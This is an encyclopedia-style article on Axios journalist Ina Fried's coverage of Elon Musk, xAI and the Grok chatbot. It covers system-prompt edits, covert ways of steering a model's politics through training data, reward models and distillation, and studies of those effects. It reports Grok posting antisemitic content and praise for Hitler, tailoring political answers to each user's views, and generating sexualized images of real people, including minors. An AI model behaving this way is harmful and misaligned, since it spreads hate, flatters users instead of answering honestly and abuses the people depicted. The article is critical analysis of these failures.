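# Ina Fried's reporting on Elon Musk, xAI and Grok

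## Ina Fried, Axios and Musk's AI company

Ina Fried is an American journalist who is chief technology correspondent of the US news site Axios and lead author of Axios AI+, its weekday newsletter on artificial intelligence. She has reported on Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and on his AI company, xAI. The company makes Grok, a chatbot that also answers people in public on X, formerly Twitter. Fried has also covered Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded and which makes ChatGPT. Her reporting draws on her own sessions with Grok, expert interviews, internal memos, talks with executives and court testimony. Her colleagues at Axios have covered the same subjects, often in the same newsletter.

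### Fried's career

Fried covered chips, personal computers and phones before she covered AI. According to her biography at the World Economic Forum, *Ina Turpen Fried*, she wrote for two newspapers in Orange County, California, covered chips for the newswire Bridge News, and then spent a decade at the technology site CNET, covering Microsoft and Apple, among other subjects. She then covered mobile technology at All Things Digital, the site of the journalists Walt Mossberg and Kara Swisher, and followed them to their next site, Recode, as a senior editor. She joined Axios in 2017 and started its technology newsletter, Login, that March with an interview in which Bill Gates promoted Microsoft's work on AI.

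Login ran until July 14, 2023. In its last edition, Axios (2023) announced that the newsletter would return the following Monday as AI+, and Fried looked back on its six years, including its misses. The Gates interview had included a prescient warning about pandemics, but also enthusiasm for virtual reality that had not held up. She had also spilled "a lot of ink" over 5G networks that had yet to change much. She wrote that she liked technology, but that it "can automate our human biases".

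In Prompt, a review feature in the new newsletter, Fried tried AI products herself. The first review ran in the July 28, 2023 edition and covered tools, some from the transcription company Otter.ai, that were marketed as letting a person attend two meetings at once. She has also long written a series on what technology companies do with people's data, "What They Know About You". A later installment examined the privacy policies of chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which she discussed on the Masters of Scale podcast in *We read the AI fine print, so you don't have to*.

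Fried has always written AI+ with others, starting with Ryan Heath. Roush (2026) reported in *Mills to cover AI for Axios* that Madison Mills became co-author in February 2026, on a team that also included the policy reporters Ashley Gold and Maria Curi.

### How an Axios story works

Axios calls its house style Smart Brevity. Stories are short and mostly bullet points, with a bold label at the start of each passage to show its purpose. Axios' AI+ of March 1, 2024 fits four items into 1,131 words. Its lead item, on Musk's suit against OpenAI, gives the news in one sentence, followed by a line under "Why it matters". "State of play" covers the allegations, and "Context" covers the company's history. "Our thought bubble" introduces the writers' own opinion, here that the suit would keep questions about OpenAI's governance alive whether or not it succeeded. "Yes, but" introduces a complication,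 such as an expert's remark, in the same edition's story about China's lead in patent filings, that having many patents does not make a successful product.

Only the "thought bubble" label reliably separates Axios's judgments from its reported facts. The lawsuit story has a passage headed "The other side", where a reader would expect OpenAI's reply. But OpenAI had not answered Axios's request for comment, and the passage instead gives Axios's own assessment that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "has made a cogent case" for building large models. A 2025 Axios article without a byline, *X's road from "everything app" to nothing app*, also gives a judgment under the heading "The big picture", where it calls X "a strip mine for AI training data". Checking whether a sentence names a source, such as a court filing, a spokesperson or a test the reporter ran, is safer than relying on the label.

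Short articles also leave out details. A reporter with three hundred words to describe a chatbot test can give the result and an example or two, but rarely every question she typed.

### Who wrote what

Readers of the March 2024 edition could also easily credit the wrong person. It opens with "Ina here", which looks like a signature for the whole edition, but Fried's colleagues reported its two main pieces. The first sentence of the lawsuit story ends with a credit to Ivana Saric and Scott Rosenberg, and Alison Snyder reported the patent story. The sign-up box at the foot of the page, which advertises scoops from Fried, Mills, Gold and Curi, doesn't show who worked on the edition either. Mills joined Axios in June 2025, so Axios must have added the box long after the edition went out.

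A greeting from Fried is therefore good evidence that she wrote an item only if the item carries no other credit. The Otter.ai review counts as hers because she introduces it in her greeting and writes about tools "I tested". Axios' July 19, 2023, edition also has an "Ina here" greeting, but its lead story, on Meta's Llama 2 model, is credited to Heath. A greeting can also show that someone else was writing. Axios' March 30, 2026, edition, whose lead story sets other AI executives against Musk, opens with "Mady here". The July 10, 2025, edition, from a week when Grok was in the news, ends with a note that "Ina is off for a well-deserved break".

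Other evidence can come from outside the newsletter. Fried's Axios author page, *Ina Fried*, lists stories under her byline. Other Axios newsletters occasionally name the writers of stories they share. Axios AM, the general morning newsletter, did this for a story by Fried and Mills on AI companies designing their own chips.

Some stories can't be firmly attributed to Fried. Axios' June 24, 2025 edition leads with Musk's plan to retrain Grok, but its greeting doesn't name the writer. The writer mentions having three real typewriters and two made of Lego, which suggests Fried, whose fondness for Lego is a running joke in AI+. That opening alone isn't enough to confirm she wrote it, so the story counts as Axios's rather than hers.

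OpenAI pays for part of Axios's expansion into local news, as Korach (2026) reported in *Axios' OpenAI Arrangement*. Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, told Columbia Journalism Review's Issie Lapowsky that when a payment seems like a fair price, "you say yes". Readers of Axios's coverage of Musk should know about this tie because OpenAI is both the defendant in Musk's lawsuit and Grok's competitor, though the funding does not show that Fried or anyone else slanted a story about him.

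### From OpenAI to xAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. Mollman (2023) wrote that he came to regard it as "effectively controlled" by Microsoft, its largest investor. He had already been warning about AI for years. In *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*, Pastis (2023) recalled one of those warnings alongside the news that he was starting an AI company.

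In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter that asked AI developers to pause for six months before building anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Nevada business records show that he was setting up his own AI company around the same time, as O'Brien (2023) noted in *Elon Musk unveils his new AI startup*. In April he told the television host Tucker Carlson that ChatGPT had a liberal bias and that he planned a "maximum truth-seeking AI" instead.

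Musk announced xAI on July 12, 2023, with the mission to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). The company's website listed twelve people including Musk, several of them from OpenAI and Google, and named Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. That Friday, Musk and his team held a public audio talk on Twitter Spaces. He said xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*). He described the goal as a superintelligent system that could solve hard problems in science and mathematics. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI aims to find out* (2023) reported that he considered 2029 a realistic date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds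 people across most intellectual tasks.

Fried's last Login, sent the same day, mentioned the talk in one line of a list of upcoming events. No fuller piece by her on the launch or the first Grok has been found.

### The argument from curiosity

Musk presented xAI as a safety project. Much safety research aims at alignment, which means getting an AI system to act on the goals and values that people intend it to have. Musk wanted to rely on the system's curiosity instead of programming morality into it. Dezeen's *Elon Musk launches xAI startup "to understand reality"* quotes his argument that an AI trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity" because "humanity is just much more interesting than not-humanity".

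The reasoning is that a "maximally curious" AI would want the world to be interesting, and a world with people is more interesting than one without them. The AI would therefore want people to survive, and nobody would first have to write down a correct list of human values, which alignment researchers find very hard. Musk was modest about the idea, calling it "the best thing that I can come up with" on AI safety.

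Musk also held that a politically correct AI would be "incredibly dangerous" because it would mislead people. The encyclopedia article *xAI (company)* gives his example, HAL 9000, the ship's computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Musk linked truth-seeking with curiosity, but they are separate claims, since a system could report facts accurately and have no interest in whether people survive.

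The culture magazine Dazed (2023) objected to the curiosity argument within days, pointing out that humans are extremely curious about nature but have kept flattening rainforests and wiping out species. The objection challenges the assumption that interest leads to protection, on which the argument depends.

A defender of Musk could reply that people clear forests for timber and farmland, and that a machine motivated only by curiosity would have no such reasons. That reply seems weak, because inquiry on a grand scale also needs energy, land and materials, and a curious machine may prefer experimenting on things to preserving them. Even if the argument works, it supports only human survival, not autonomy, since someone fascinated by beetles has a reason to keep some but no particular reason to leave them free. It is also unclear how to make a machine curious in the required sense. O'Brien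 remarked at the launch that the company had said little beyond its mission statement.

### The first Grok

xAI's first product arrived on the weekend of November 4, 2023, when the company opened an early version of Grok to a small group of testers. The name is a verb from a Robert Heinlein novel and means to understand something thoroughly. xAI said that it had modeled the chatbot on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and promised wit, "a rebellious streak" and answers to "spicy questions" that most other systems reject.

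Grok is a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and after each attempt the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the right fragment slightly more likely. The text and images a model learns from are its training data. After training, the company can still direct the chatbot with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message, such as to be brief, to be funny or to avoid a subject. Training takes weeks or months and a great deal of computing power, but an employee can rewrite a system prompt in minutes because it is ordinary text.

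Musk said that Grok "loves sarcasm" and joked that he had no idea who could have guided it that way. Someone did so through its training, its instructions or both, but a user who sees only the answers can't easily tell which.

Grok was trained partly on posts from X and also drew current information from the site, which Musk called an advantage over rivals. David Meyer, in Fortune's *xAI's 'rebellious' Grok chatbot may amuse Elon Musk and his fans*, was less sure because X carried so much misinformation. xAI reported that Grok beat GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model, but trailed GPT-4. Meyer thought that respectable for a system with a couple of months' training, but he found it "awfully strange" that a company founded on safety would introduce itself with a sarcastic chatbot. His criticism was fair, since nothing in the release tested whether Grok was curious or whether curiosity made it safer.

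Hardly anyone outside the company could check the other claims either. Axios made this point in its own report that weekend. Part of that report survives, without an author's name, in a repost by the blog Joe.My.God. (2023). Axios also noted that xAI called Grok a "frontier" model, a word that would bring it under testing requirements that the White House and an international AI safety summit in Britain had just drawn up. Axios put Grok's training time at four months, twice Meyer's figure and nearly all the time since xAI's announcement.

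Grok was to start as an extra for subscribers to X's most expensive plan, at $16 a month. In March 2025 Musk made X a subsidiary of xAI, so one company now owned the chatbot, much of the material it was trained on and the platform where it posted publicly. Axios wrote in *X's road from "everything app" to nothing app* that the social network now served mainly to supply Grok with human writing, live information, users and testers.

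SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026, and the AI business was renamed SpaceXAI. On October 4, 2026, Musk said he would rename it again, to SpaceXSI. President Trump had been urging people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Reuters reported in *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

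## Testing Grok 3 and explaining how a chatbot is steered

Musk introduced Grok 3 in a livestream on February 17, 2025, and promised that it would favor truth over "political correctness". He had also called it "based", slang for speaking your mind no matter who objects. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said its reasoning was about as good as that of OpenAI's best models, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. But Grok 3 was unfinished, and in Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot*, Musk tells people who want "a more polished version" to wait a week.

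### A day of questions

Axios' *Quest for Grok 3's edgy side* (2025), which led the AI+ newsletter on February 19, describes a day spent testing how "based" Grok 3 was. The writer, who uses "I" but isn't named, thanks Scott Rosenberg and Megan Morrone for editing. As the newsletter's lead writer, Fried is the most likely author, but there is no other evidence for this.

Musk had offered as evidence a screenshot in which Grok 3 called the technology news site The Information "garbage" and recommended X instead. When Axios asked about the site on a test account, Grok called it a "solid source" but said it had some hype and bias and that readers shouldn't treat it "like gospel". NBC News also asked and repeatedly got praise for the site's in-depth reporting, according to *On Musk, Grok, and the Press* in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). Neither attempt proves the screenshot false. Earlier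 messages in Musk's conversation may have influenced the answer, or he may have picked the most striking of several answers.

Grok gave the standard answers on matters of fact, such as that Joe Biden won the 2020 election and that the Fourteenth Amendment guarantees birthright citizenship. It answered that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs are not inherently racist but can become racist in practice if they go by race alone. Musk has said that the financier George Soros "hates humanity". Grok called this "a matter of interpretation, not a verifiable fact", described Soros's donations and his critics' complaints, and noted that no statement by Soros confirms it. The longer web version, Axios' *Musk's "based" Grok 3 takes the middle of the road* (2025), adds a question about whether white people in America are oppressed. Grok replied "Broadly, no", but said that poor whites face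 real struggles. Axios concluded that the chatbot sometimes used edgier wording but "remains largely mainstream".

The clearest contrast with a rival came when Axios asked whether transgender women are women. Grok's answer began by saying that one can approach the question "from different perspectives", then went through biology, identity and social constructs without choosing among them. ChatGPT's answer began "Yes, transgender women are women", then distinguished gender identity from biological sex and cited the agreement of major medical, psychological and human rights organizations. Which answer was more neutral depends on whether one thinks the question is open, and testing chatbots can't settle that. But Grok's answer was hardly "based", in the sense of stating an opinion no matter who objects, because it didn't take a side.

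Axios also judged that Grok was more willing than other chatbots to treat conspiracy theories as open to legitimate debate. The answers it published provide little support for this judgment. The question about Soros comes closest to a conspiracy theory, and Axios printed no other chatbot's reply to it.

Seven published questions and one day of testing can't measure a chatbot's politics. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. If Grok called The Information garbage in one run out of five, a reporter who asked once would have an 80% chance of missing it. Axios didn't say how often it repeated a question, but it warned that Grok 3 was still in beta and that readers might get other answers. The test is more useful as a check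 on Musk's advertising, since he had promised a chatbot with a bold character and ordinary questions didn't bring it out.

Mainstream answers aren't necessarily accurate. That same week, the Columbia Journalism Review tested Grok 3 by giving it quotes from 200 news articles and asking where each came from. The chatbot identified the right article 21 percent of the time, got every detail right in five cases and never declined to answer. More than half of its replies linked to error pages.

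### The "white genocide" posts

xAI was meanwhile changing Grok's answers through its system prompt. In February 2025 X users discovered that an update to the prompt had stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. The company blamed "an ex-OpenAI employee that hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and reversed the change, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts.

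On May 14 a prompt change caused a much more visible problem. For several hours Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering people on X, whatever they had asked about, including Medicaid cuts and the renaming of the streaming service HBO Max. When a baseball podcast asked about a shortstop's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Andrew Childers, not Fried, wrote Axios's story on the episode.

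xAI said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account on X at about 3:15 that morning. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which the company said violated its policies. This explanation fits the symptoms. A prompt comes ahead of every conversation, so a badly worded instruction about South Africa can surface in an answer about baseball. Two computer scientists had already told 404 Media that the prompt was the likely cause, because editing it is the quickest way to change a chatbot's output if you don't care what else changes.

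In the Associated Press report that Newsday carried, xAI attributes the change to an employee but doesn't name the person or explain why they did it. Musk, who is from South Africa, often shares claims about violence against white people there, which makes people suspect him but isn't evidence that he ordered the edit. Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci a purported text of the new instruction. Platformer rightly warned against relying on it, since chatbots invent things about themselves as readily as about anything else. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to hire staff to monitor the answers around the clock.

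### Three ways to build in a preference

The following month Musk proposed a much more ambitious change than a new prompt, writing that xAI would use its next model, Grok 3.5, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling gaps and deleting errors, and then retrain Grok on the result. He complained of "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data. Axios covered the plan on June 24, 2025, in *Musk's thumb on history's scale* (2025), the AI+ item whose authorship is uncertain, and in a web version, *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025). xAI did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

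The article's most useful part is a short explanation of how a company can build preferences into a model in ways that have wider effects than a prompt and are harder to detect. The most obvious way is to change the training data. If most of the passages about a subject in that data take one view, the model becomes more likely to produce that view. A company can add sources it likes, remove others or, as Musk proposed, have a model rewrite all of the data.

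Rewriting has a weakness because Grok 3.5 would have learned from the same uncorrected text that Musk complained about. It would have no independent way to distinguish an error from a fact that rarely appeared in that text, so somebody would have to supply the standard. Musk asked X users for "divisive facts", meaning things that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", and their suggestions included Holocaust denial.

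Companies can also reward the answers they prefer after the main training. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes the procedure. The chatbot writes typically four to nine answers to the same prompt, and people rank them from best to worst. A second program, the reward model, learns from many of these rankings to predict how people would rate a new answer. The company then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings.

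Political preferences enter through the company's guidelines for the people who rank answers, and through those people's own judgment. Training pushes the model toward ChatGPT's answer if the guidelines favor a direct yes to the question about transgender women, and toward Grok's if they favor setting out perspectives. Two companies could therefore start with the same text and end up with the two answers that Axios printed. As a side effect, models learn to agree with whoever is asking, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with people.

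The last method in the article is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies mostly use it to make small, cheap models. A large model answers many prompts, and the small one learns to produce similar answers. To add what Axios calls an "ideological twist", a company could instruct the large model to answer from some political position, then train the small model on those answers without the instruction. The small model would then answer from that position by default. Musk's plan combined distillation with a change of training data, because the new Grok would have learned from text written by an older Grok.

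xAI's promise to publish its prompts was welcome, but it covered only the kind of steering that is easiest to catch, since anyone can read a published prompt and object to a line in it. Preferences that come from training are spread across billions of numbers, so readers can't find a specific line to object to.

### Chowdhury's argument

Axios's main outside source was Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who runs the organization Humane Intelligence. She expected changing the training data to be "fairly expensive" but thought xAI might well try it. Her larger point was that Musk was unusual mainly for his candor. She told Axios that other companies were having the same conversations and that "Elon is just dumb enough to say the quiet part out loud". A few companies control the powerful models, and their incentives may differ from their users' interests. She suggested that society could treat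 such models somewhat like utilities instead of asking the companies to be good.

Axios told its readers that Chowdhury worked at Twitter until Musk dismissed her in November 2022. She has reason to dislike him, which may have influenced her choice of the word "dumb". But her argument is about concentrated control, and it would be just as strong if Musk had never gone into AI. The utility idea needs more work. A regulator can set the price of electricity without deciding what people use it for, but a regulator of chatbots would soon have to rule on which answers are fair. Governments also have preferences. Trump signed an order that AI must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and Schaul (2026) reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that the order made Democrats fear a tilt to the right.

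To support the claim that other companies also steer their models, Axios cited image generators from Google and Meta. Both companies had apparently tried to compensate for a lack of diversity in the generators' training images, and the generators produced Black founding fathers and racially diverse Nazis. Axios grouped these images with the South Africa posts as hallucinations, the usual term for a model's confident errors. The term fits the posts poorly, since by xAI's own account Grok was following an instruction. The comparison is also limited because Google and Meta seem to have overcorrected for a gap in their data, while Musk was publicly asking for answers closer to his own opinions.

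### Later measurements of Grok's answers

The newsletter version of the June article told readers to "expect more of Musk's thumb-on-the-scale approach" as governments and businesses built models with preferred answers. The forecast held up for Grok. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that Grok told a user the greatest threat to Western civilization was misinformation, and Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Within a day or so of the complaint, Grok's answer had changed to low fertility rates.

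That example comes from a New York Times analysis in which reporters put 41 political questions from the research organization NORC to Grok, using the system prompts that xAI had applied at different times (The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method). By July 11, 2025, the week of Grok's antisemitic posts, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. Changing the prompts evidently could shift Grok's answers, but not always in the direction Musk wanted.

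Timoneda's experiment is the best later measurement because it also varies the user's political identity. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned identity over several messages, asked "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda ran fifty conversations for each combination of model and identity, testing Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 that July. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), and Timoneda counted answers that took no position as refusals, not as moderate views.

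| User's identity | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.2 | 3.9 to 4.7, depending on the turn |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 0 (two answers only) | 0.83 |

When Grok 3 took a position, it told both liberals and conservatives roughly what they wanted to hear. Grok 4.3 still did this for conservatives but no longer did it for liberals. If refusals are scored as 5, Grok 3 averages 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averages 4.72, and the change nearly disappears.

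In 2025, Axios could not have seen what these numbers show, because its published questions included nothing about the person asking, and a single tester can't know what answers someone with other politics would get. Under Timoneda's rules, Grok's answer on transgender women would have counted as a refusal.

The comparison of the two models covers one topic and relies on a single AI judge, though in the main study a second judge agreed with it about 94 percent of the time. Timoneda also stresses that the data show that Grok changed but not why. xAI may have intended the change, or it may be a by-product of other training decisions. In the main study, Grok also moved toward skeptical users' views on climate change. Its answers averaged 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when the user had revealed nothing, but 6.78 with strong skeptics. It condemned Nazism to every user.

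Whether Grok now leans right overall depends on the test. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), calls the evidence mixed, and it is.

The Decoder reported that in the Washington Post's June 2026 test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggested this may be because Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their outputs, which would have worked against Musk's aims. *PoliticsBench* (2026) ran eight models through 20 role-played scenarios and placed Grok slightly right of center, but Grok's answers varied so much that the lean could be due to chance. The other seven models leaned clearly left.

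A test before the 2026 midterm elections gave a far more lopsided result. The research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races, three times each, and told them not to hedge. When Grok chose between the major parties, it picked the Republican 952 times out of 1,038, or 92 percent. GPT picked the Democrat 97 percent of the time. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives these counts and adds that both companies' consumer apps refused to answer the question.

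What Grok found online may have strongly influenced its choices. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39 percent of its answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. That follow-up changed two things at once, so it can't prove that the search results were responsible.

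Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, is a partial counterpart to Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. The shift followed the politicians' own ideology, with biographies of the most liberal moving further left and those of the most conservative moving further right. Biographies of Republicans whose races had received money from Musk's political action committee showed no extra tilt, which is evidence against crude favoritism. The study did not test any model trained on the articles.

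Musk still sees training data as a way to steer Grok. In August 2026 he told SpaceX employees that Grok would learn from the "sum total" of the company's information and inherit their "thoughts and ideas and beliefs" (Fortune, 2026).

Less evidence supports the wider part of Axios's forecast, about governments and other businesses. Brookings, a Washington think tank, tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that they had changed little in response to the new politics in Washington, with Grok the one noticeable exception. Some businesses have tried to steer their chatbots. The social network Gab says it built its model, Arya, on "conservative principles", but in the Washington Post's test Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one.

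## The antisemitic posts of July 2025 and later harms from Grok

On July 4, 2025, two weeks after asking X users for "divisive facts", Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Around that weekend, the company added new lines to Grok's published system prompt. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), these included instructions to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

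*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the second instruction applied only to claims that Grok could substantiate. Fortune published the article on the morning of July 8, when users' only complaint was still that Grok had moved to the right. Grok had told one user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental".

### The posts of July 8

The best-known exchange began with a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which called children who had died in floods at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok condemned the post and then remarked on the surname, adding "Every damn time, as they say", a phrase that antisemites use about Jewish names. CBS News reported that when users asked what it meant, Grok described a pattern of people with names like Steinberg in "extreme leftist activism". Another user asked which 20th-century figure would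 best deal with the problem. Grok named Hitler and, when asked a follow-up question, described camps as an effective method. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

Around 6 p.m. Eastern time, a post from Grok's account blamed "an earlier model iteration". That explanation is doubtful because xAI didn't replace Grok 3 until the following night. About an hour later, the account announced that xAI was removing the posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Czopek attributes both messages to Grok, but Axios attributes the second to the company. Who wrote the message matters because xAI uses the same account for its own announcements and the chatbot's automatic replies. The automatic replies are not evidence of what the company knows. Late that night, xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness, according to Axios' July 9, 2025, edition.

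### What caused them

On July 9, Musk attributed the posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". That explanation fits the Hitler answer, which followed a leading question, but it fits the surname remark less well, because nobody appears to have asked what the name implied.

xAI gave a longer account on July 12, when it apologized on Grok's X account. It blamed outdated code that had been active for 16 hours and had given Grok extra instructions, such as to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending the politically correct. Grok had therefore echoed extremist posts. The company stressed that the underlying language model was not the cause.

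Outside experts partly blamed the training data. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, the journalism nonprofit that owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that a single sentence in a prompt can fundamentally change a chatbot's answers, but he also pointed to Grok's training on posts from X. Axios went further, arguing in a passage labeled as its own opinion that Grok's slurs should surprise no one, because Musk had loosened the rules on hate speech after buying Twitter and then trained Grok on what people posted there.

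These explanations are compatible, since a prompt can bring out what a model has learned from antisemitic posts. The new instructions can explain why the outburst came on July 8, but training on X can't, since Grok had been learning from the site since 2023. Still, the 16 hours of bad code can't account for all of Grok's antisemitic posts. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* noted that Grok had already written on July 5 that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios.

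xAI's response doesn't settle the question. The company removed instructions, deleted posts, took Grok offline for a time and said it had started to block hate speech, so nobody outside xAI could tell which step stopped the posts. Blocking also doesn't repair the model, because a filter only checks finished answers.

### Fried's absence and the launch of Grok 4

The July 9 edition of AI+ opens with an unnamed writer, about to go on vacation for a week and a half, joking that the time is sure to be quiet. The writer is almost certainly Fried, since the next day's edition reports that Ina is away.

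Nothing identifies Fried as the author of either version of the Grok story, which Axios published on its website on July 8 and condensed for the July 9 edition of AI+. It ran second in the newsletter, behind an item on Samsung's folding phones. The newsletter version also softened the opinion slightly, changing the statement that Musk had "intentionally chosen to create" the problem to one that he had created it for himself.

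Scott Rosenberg wrote Axios' July 10 newsletter and reported on the Grok 4 launch, which Musk had streamed late the night before. Musk called the model "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously", and his team showed it solving an advanced math problem. It faltered when they asked for an opera about Diet Coke. Rosenberg, who watched the event, reported that nobody mentioned the antisemitic posts in an hour of demonstrations, though he couldn't see what xAI was doing about the problem out of public view.

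Grok 4 was a strong model for its time, though the tests cited here did not measure whether it would praise Hitler. It scored 25.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, 3.8 points ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Platformer's *Grok is on the rocks* (2025) reported that Grok 4 trailed its rivals on practical tasks such as coding.

Other Axios reporters covered the aftermath. Maria Curi discussed Grok on television on July 12, in Good Morning America's *Musk unveils new AI chatbot after antisemitic tear* (2025). The AI+ edition of July 17, which doesn't name its writer but was published during Fried's vacation, argued that xAI could become the "Fox News" of AI. It said some customers would choose a chatbot for its ideology, and a few might not even mind praise for Hitler. Axios was unsure whether that market could support a company spending an estimated $1 billion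 a month. xAI still announced a deal with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million within days of the posts.

We found no piece by Fried on the July posts from after her return, but one may exist, since her Axios author page lists only recent stories.

### Sexualized images

Fried did cover the next major controversy. In December 2025, xAI gave all X users tools for making and editing images with Grok. They could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. Late that month, such requests flooded the site.

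Fortune reported an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, or about 190 a minute. The center estimated that 23,000 images appeared to depict children, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) gave a lower total of at least 1.8 million, but they counted images of women that Grok had shared publicly. Neither total measures crimes, because a sexualized image, such as a picture of an adult in a bikini, can be legal.

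Axios first reported on the images of minors on January 2, 2026, in *Elon Musk's Grok under fire for generating explicit AI images of minors*. Users had made Grok remove the clothing from pictures of a 14-year-old actress. The story credits its analysis to Ashley Gold, not Fried. xAI and X had not answered Axios's request for comment. The closest thing to a company response in the story is a Grok post saying that "we" were urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards", which may have been only an automatic reply to a user.

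The firmest evidence of Fried's own coverage is a radio interview of just under six minutes on January 5, WBUR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok churns out sexualized images* (2026). She probably also wrote the lead item in the next morning's AI+, although her name isn't in its greeting. For that item, Axios looked at Grok's public replies and found it still putting "women, men and even objects into bikinis". This simple check included no count and didn't cover what people made in private, but it showed that the problem was still publicly visible three days after the post about urgent fixes.

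On January 9 xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app still let people generate images for free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). X then announced further changes to stop Grok from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and the European Union opened an investigation.

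### Who is liable

Musk and X's safety team warned that users who asked for illegal images would face consequences. For its January 6, 2026, edition, Axios asked lawyers whether the company was responsible too. Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, said it was, because "the company is creating this new material". He added that a court can hold both the user and the company liable.

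The main legal obstacle is Section 230, the US law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Senator Ron Wyden told Axios that it doesn't cover content a chatbot generates. His reading is persuasive for these images because, although a user supplies the photo and the request, Grok makes the altered picture and posts it under its own name. A defender of xAI could compare Grok to photo-editing software, whose maker isn't usually liable for what customers do with it, but the comparison is weak because such software doesn't publish the results. Still, a day later, Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* (2026) called liability for chatbots' outputs an unsettled question.

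People and governments have since taken the question to court. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator, sued over images including one of her in a bikini covered with swastikas, and xAI countersued. In March 2026, three minors filed a proposed class action against xAI in federal court (Mealey's, *Minors Sue XAI Over Grok's Alleged Creation Of Illegal Nude Images*, 2026). Baltimore sued xAI the same month under its consumer protection law (Stempel, *Baltimore sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok sexual 'deepfakes'*, 2026). In July, xAI sued a user whom it accused of making child sexual abuse material with Grok (Maruf, *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*).

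Virginia and Oregon sued Musk companies on November 23, 2026. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes both suits as consumer protection cases that draw heavily on news outlets' investigations. Virginia alleges that X misled the public in January about its new restrictions, since users could still make sexualized images through the separate app and website. The state can compare what X announced with what the app allowed, so it doesn't have to establish who created each image to prove that claim.

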